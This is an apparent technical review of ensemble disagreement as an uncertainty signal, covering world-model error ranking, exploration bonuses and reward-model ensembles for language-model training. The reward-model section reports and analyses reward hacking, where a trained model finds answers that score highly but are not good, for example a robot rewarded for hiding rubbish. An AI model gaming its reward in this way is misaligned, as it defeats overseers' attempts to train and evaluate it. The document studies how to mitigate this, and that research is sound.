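Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested how well disagreement ranks the errors of learned world models. Five networks, trained from different random starting points on one frozen image encoder, predicted the future of a simulated running cheetah. Vakalis compared their disagreement with their actual error using rank correlation, which is 1 if both rank the inputs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

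The correlation was 0.678 for actions from a policy trained on the task, which resemble the training data. For random actions it was 0.027, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A follow-up test varied the starting situation and the actions separately, and the correlation fell as either moved away from the training data.

Each correlation compares inputs within one group, so disagreement may still have been higher for random actions as a whole. That would be enough for an agent to detect that its actions were unfamiliar. But disagreement did not show which predictions for unfamiliar actions were worst. An agent that plans with the model needs this information to choose among those actions.

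Vakalis also added a measure of distance from the training data in feature space, which is closely related to the elliptical bonus. Weighting the two measures equally raised the overall correlation by 0.024 for the original five networks. Vakalis then applied the same formula to three training runs of each of two other world models.

| World model | Disagreement alone | Distance alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
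| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.756 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.388 |

Disagreement ranked errors better than distance did, and adding distance made the ranking slightly worse. Both comparisons used the same task and one fixed way of combining the measures, so another combination could still help.

### Vehicles that the ensemble never sees

Disagreement can also be low because the members predict the wrong thing. In *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, Haklidir (2026) studied a simulated car that learns to drive with some surrounding vehicles hidden from it. During training, a teacher that sees every vehicle guides the car. An ensemble of five networks predicts the car's next observation, and the car imitates the teacher more closely when the networks disagree.

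Hidden vehicles appear as zeros in both the inputs and the training labels. The ensemble members can therefore predict the observations well and agree with one another even when a vehicle is hidden nearby. With half of the vehicles hidden, the weight on the teacher's guidance fell to its minimum within about the first 3,000 of 50,000 training steps. The table gives average returns over three runs in this setting.

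| Weight on the teacher's guidance | Average return | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Decreases on a fixed schedule | 116.5 | 103.3 |
| Constant, 0.1 | 105.6 | 74.7 |
| Constant, 0.01 | 96.2 | 55.6 |
| Depends on disagreement | 89.2 | 72.5 |
| No teacher | 75.2 | 61.7 |

A schedule that ignored uncertainty did best. The method based on disagreement varied less between runs than either constant weight did, which Haklidir attributes to strong guidance early in training. The schedule also provides strong early guidance. With only three runs, the order of the middle rows is uncertain.

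Haklidir proposes training the ensemble to predict all vehicles, including hidden ones, but did not test this, and it may not be enough. If two situations look identical to the car and differ only in the position of a hidden vehicle, members trained on squared error would all learn the average of the two positions and agree again, as they do about a screen that shows random images. More data of the same kind cannot reduce this uncertainty for a model that receives only the car's observations, so a predicted variance would reflect it better than disagreement.

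### Why members agree on the same mistake

Ensemble members usually learn from the same data with the same architecture, and often start from the same pretrained network. They therefore tend to make similar errors. Suppose each member's error has variance $v$, and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. For $M$ members,

$$\text{error variance of the average} = v\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\Big), \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = v(1-\rho),$$

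where disagreement is the sample variance across members. With $v = 1$ and five members, this gives the following values.

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

As the correlation rises, the ensemble becomes less accurate but appears more certain. Adding members does not solve the problem, because at a correlation of 0.9 the error variance of the average cannot fall below 0.9. The collapse theorem describes the extreme case, in which all members converge to the same prediction.

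If the errors are normal, the disagreement at an input is also statistically independent of the average's actual error there. Disagreement can then rank errors only if $v$ differs between inputs and the correlation does not rise where $v$ does. This may be one reason a measure works near the training data and fails elsewhere.

Separate training runs can share serious faults. In Vakalis's tests, all three runs of LeWorldModel predicted the effect of actions on the cheetah's speed less accurately than if they had predicted no effect. Their disagreement would be low only if they made similar wrong predictions, and the tests do not show whether they did. Vakalis also cites a finding by Berger and colleagues (2026) that disagreement can fall during an imagined sequence while the physical error grows.

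### Reward models for language models

Shared mistakes matter in practice when language models learn from human feedback. A reward model learns from human judgements to score answers, and the language model then trains to get high scores. Reward hacking occurs when the language model finds answers that score well but aren't good. An ensemble of reward models should help if its members make different mistakes. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) cites Coste et al. (2023) and Eisenstein et al. (2023) among those who proposed ensembles for this purpose.

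In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues (2023) found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data can give very different rewards once the language model's answers change. Ensembles generalized better than single reward models, and they worked better when members were pretrained with different random seeds than when only the fine-tuning seeds differed. This is what the formula predicts if members from one pretrained network have more strongly correlated errors. Even the more diverse ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all members shared some error patterns.

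*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that Gleave and Irving (2022) found an ensemble's uncertainty estimates to be only weakly related to the reward model's error. Using the estimates to choose new training examples was no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving attributed these results partly to the similarity of the ensemble members, which were fine-tuned from the same language model.

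Training against the ensemble makes shared errors more harmful because it favors answers with high scores. Suppose the language model generates 100 equally good answers and the one with the highest score is kept. If scoring errors are normal with variance 1, a single reward model overestimates the chosen answer by 2.5 on average. Averaging five reward models with independent errors reduces this to 1.1, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the overestimate is still 2.4.

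Designers can combine the scores more cautiously. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common rules follow from one formula,

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where the average runs over the plausible rewards $r$, such as the members' scores. In training, $\beta$ is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the original language model. When $\beta$ is very large, $\tilde r$ is the mean score, and as $\beta$ approaches 0 it becomes the lowest score. For large but finite $\beta$ it is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$.

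The table applies the formula to three answers scored by four reward models. The last answer has a true value of 0, but all four models make the same error in scoring it.

| Scores | Mean | $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 1$ | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 2, −2 | 1 | 0.84 | −0.67 | −2 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 (shared mistake) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A smaller $\beta$ lowers the value of the answer on which the models disagree, but the shared mistake wins under every rule.

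Using models from different developers does not guarantee different mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was trained on the average judgement of four evaluators. The evaluators came from different model families, and one was the model being trained. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but reward hacking still occurred, apparently because the model found strategies that worked on several evaluators. Because the experiment used a plain average, it does not show how well a penalty for disagreement would have worked.

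*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the weight of rewards when an ensemble of Q-functions disagrees or when human annotators give different scores. It reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents than with the comparison methods. The method assumes that the reward error is bounded by a function that increases with both kinds of disagreement. Shared mistakes violate this assumption. If a cleaning robot earns a reward for hiding rubbish, every Q-function will eventually learn the same high value for doing so. The method then depends on disagreement among the annotators, who were simulated in these experiments.

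### Counting the same uncertainty only once

Agents can still learn faster with imperfect measures. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) compared several exploration bonuses inside the same world-model agent. Its own bonus, conditional information gain, addresses a weakness of Plan2Explore, which rewards disagreement separately at each step of an imagined sequence. An agent can therefore plan to visit the same uncertain corridor 15 times and receive the full bonus each time, although the first visit would already provide much of the information.

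Let $\delta_k^{(t)}$ be the difference between member $k$'s prediction at step $t$ and the ensemble's average. The new method calculates how similar the disagreement is at steps $j$ and $t$,

$$K_{jt} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^M \delta_k^{(j)} \cdot \delta_k^{(t)},$$

and gives step $t$ the bonus

$$r_t = \log\big(K_{tt} + c - \mathbf{k}^\top (K_{<t} + cI)^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{k}$ contains the similarities between step $t$ and the earlier steps, $K_{<t}$ contains those among the earlier steps, and $c$ is an estimate of the noise. The subtracted term is the part of the disagreement that the earlier steps would already resolve.

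Suppose two steps each have a disagreement of 4 and the noise is 1. If the members disagree in unrelated ways at the two steps, $K_{12} = 0$ and the second step's bonus is $\log 5 = 1.61$. If they disagree in exactly the same way at both steps, $K_{12} = 4$ and the bonus is $\log(5 - 16/5) = 0.59$. Plan2Explore would give the second step the same bonus in both cases.

The comparison covered twelve tasks without rewards, with five runs per task. In five of the tasks, the agent could trigger random changes in the image, such as new floor colours. Conditional information gain scored clearly higher overall than the other methods. On a task with seven rooms in a row, it reached the goal about ten times as often as plain disagreement. Both methods used the same ensemble and training procedure, so the gain came from the bonus and the different data it led the agent to collect.

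E3B had the lowest overall score. Multiplying its bonus by the ensemble's disagreement scored lower than disagreement alone, although the product was the best method on one noisy puzzle. In the grid tasks with random image changes, E3B and the product almost never succeeded. As with the messages in MiniHack, E3B's encoder probably kept the colour changes because they reveal the agent's action.

These results are compatible with E3B's success on MiniHack, because E3B was designed for long real episodes and this comparison applied it to imagined sequences of about 15 steps, using its published settings without further tuning. The study measured only how much the agents explored or how often they succeeded, so it does not show whether conditional information gain tracks model error better than the alternatives.

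In an ablation, exploration stopped early when the method used the full covariance matrix of the predictions instead of $K$. This confirms a problem with small ensembles, since with five members both that matrix and the representation covariance have at most four non-zero eigenvalues, whereas $K$ can have one for every step.

### Exploring with ensembles of return distributions

*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) introduced EDE, a method that uses disagreement between return distributions to prepare agents for new environments. EDE trains five heads that each predict 200 quantiles of the return. It separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty with the quantile formulas of Clements and colleagues, and chooses actions by expected value plus a multiple of the epistemic standard deviation.

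Exploration can help an agent in a new environment. In one small example, an agent learned to reach a goal in a 5 × 5 grid from one corner and then had to reach it from another. It often failed to find the best route from the new corner when it had explored randomly. It reliably found that route when it had received a bonus for rarely tried actions, because it had already explored states that the original route did not need.

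On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, agents trained on 200 levels and were then tested on others. EDE's median score was almost three times that of the same kind of agent with random exploration. The agent did significantly worse when it used total uncertainty instead of only the epistemic part. This supports separating the two parts, because the same image can lead to different returns on different levels, and the agent cannot identify which level it is in.

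The average does not show how much results varied between games. On Dodgeball, EDE scored 13.3 and PPO, a standard method that learns a policy directly, scored 1.6. On Miner, EDE scored 0.7 and PPO scored 8.4. On Crafter, a survival game, EDE raised an existing agent's score from 4.3 to 11.7. However, the researchers also doubled the batch size, removed prioritized replay and changed how the agent represents return distributions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of exploration.

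Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty estimates in reinforcement learning generally contain errors, but argue that even biased estimates help exploration. The number of heads hardly mattered in a test on eight games, but the test used only one run per setting.

### Practice goals that are neither too easy nor too hard

Disagreement can help an agent choose practice goals even when it does not follow the amount of data. In *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement*, Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto (2020) trained robots to reach many goals. Before each episode, three Q-functions estimate the value of each goal in a random set, and the agent picks a goal with probability proportional to the standard deviation of its three estimates.

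Early in training, the robot always reaches nearby goals and never reaches distant ones, so the three Q-functions agree about both. They disagree most about goals that the robot reaches only sometimes, which are useful to practise. All three may give a distant goal the value of certain failure even if a route to it exists, so low disagreement does not mean that the robot has learned much about that goal. This would be a serious error in a measure of missing data, but it helps the robot avoid goals that are still too hard.

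The method learned faster than random goal selection on most of the 16 robot and maze tasks in the main comparison. On the mazes, ten Q-functions worked no better than three, and replacing the standard deviation with its square or exponential made little difference. Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto conclude that the method does not need very accurate uncertainty estimates. The study does not compare disagreement with a direct estimate of how often the robot succeeds, and such an estimate might select much the same goals.

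### When an ensemble makes its members worse

An ensemble can also slow learning. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) found that ensemble members that share data can perform significantly worse than an agent trained alone. They attribute this to the small fraction of the data that each member collects itself and the difficulty of learning from the other members' actions.

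When ten ensemble members take equal turns acting, each collects only 10% of the data. If one member overestimates the value of an action that the others avoid, little of the data can correct its error. This resembles learning from a fixed dataset, except that the member can still try the action on its own turn and correct its estimate.

Storing more past data or using a smaller ensemble either failed to solve the problem consistently or reduced the benefits of the ensemble. Lin and colleagues showed that better representation learning, through a method called Cross-Ensemble Representation Learning, can counteract the problem in both discrete and continuous control tasks.

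Voting among ensemble members complicates comparisons between exploration methods, because a member may explore well but act poorly, and the vote hides the poor performance. A fairer test would also report each member's score.

### What the measures cost

The computation an ensemble needs depends mainly on how much of the network its members share and how often they train. The table gives training times relative to a simpler version of the same agent.

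| Addition | Compared with | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| Five small dynamics models (driving study) | One such model | 1.25 |
| Three return-distribution heads (EDE) | One head | 1.7 |
| Five return-distribution heads (EDE) | One head | 2.5 |
| Conditional information gain | Plain disagreement in the same ensemble | About 1.1 |

EDE needs a lot of computation even though its heads share most of the network, because each head trains on its own batch of data. Conditional information gain adds less than 1% to the number of calculations, since the ensemble's predictions account for most of them, but it lengthened training by about 10%. The computation it needs grows with the cube of the sequence length, so it would be harder to use over episodes of several hundred steps.

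The elliptical bonus needs only one encoder and one matrix. After each step, the agent can update the inverse matrix directly:

$$\Lambda^{-1} \leftarrow \Lambda^{-1} - \frac{\Lambda^{-1}\phi\,\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}}{1 + \phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}.$$

With 512 features, the matrix has about 262,000 entries, and one update takes roughly as much computation as a few small network layers. The representation covariance requires several forward networks, but computing the variance of a Q-value then takes only one inner product per network, so the agent doesn't need to store the full matrix.

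For language models, a full ensemble requires several large reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less computation, in which members share one network and have separate linear heads or LoRA adapters (small trainable additions). In a comparison it cites, the adapters were more effective against reward hacking than the heads. Sharing more of the network saves computation, but the members then have more errors in common.
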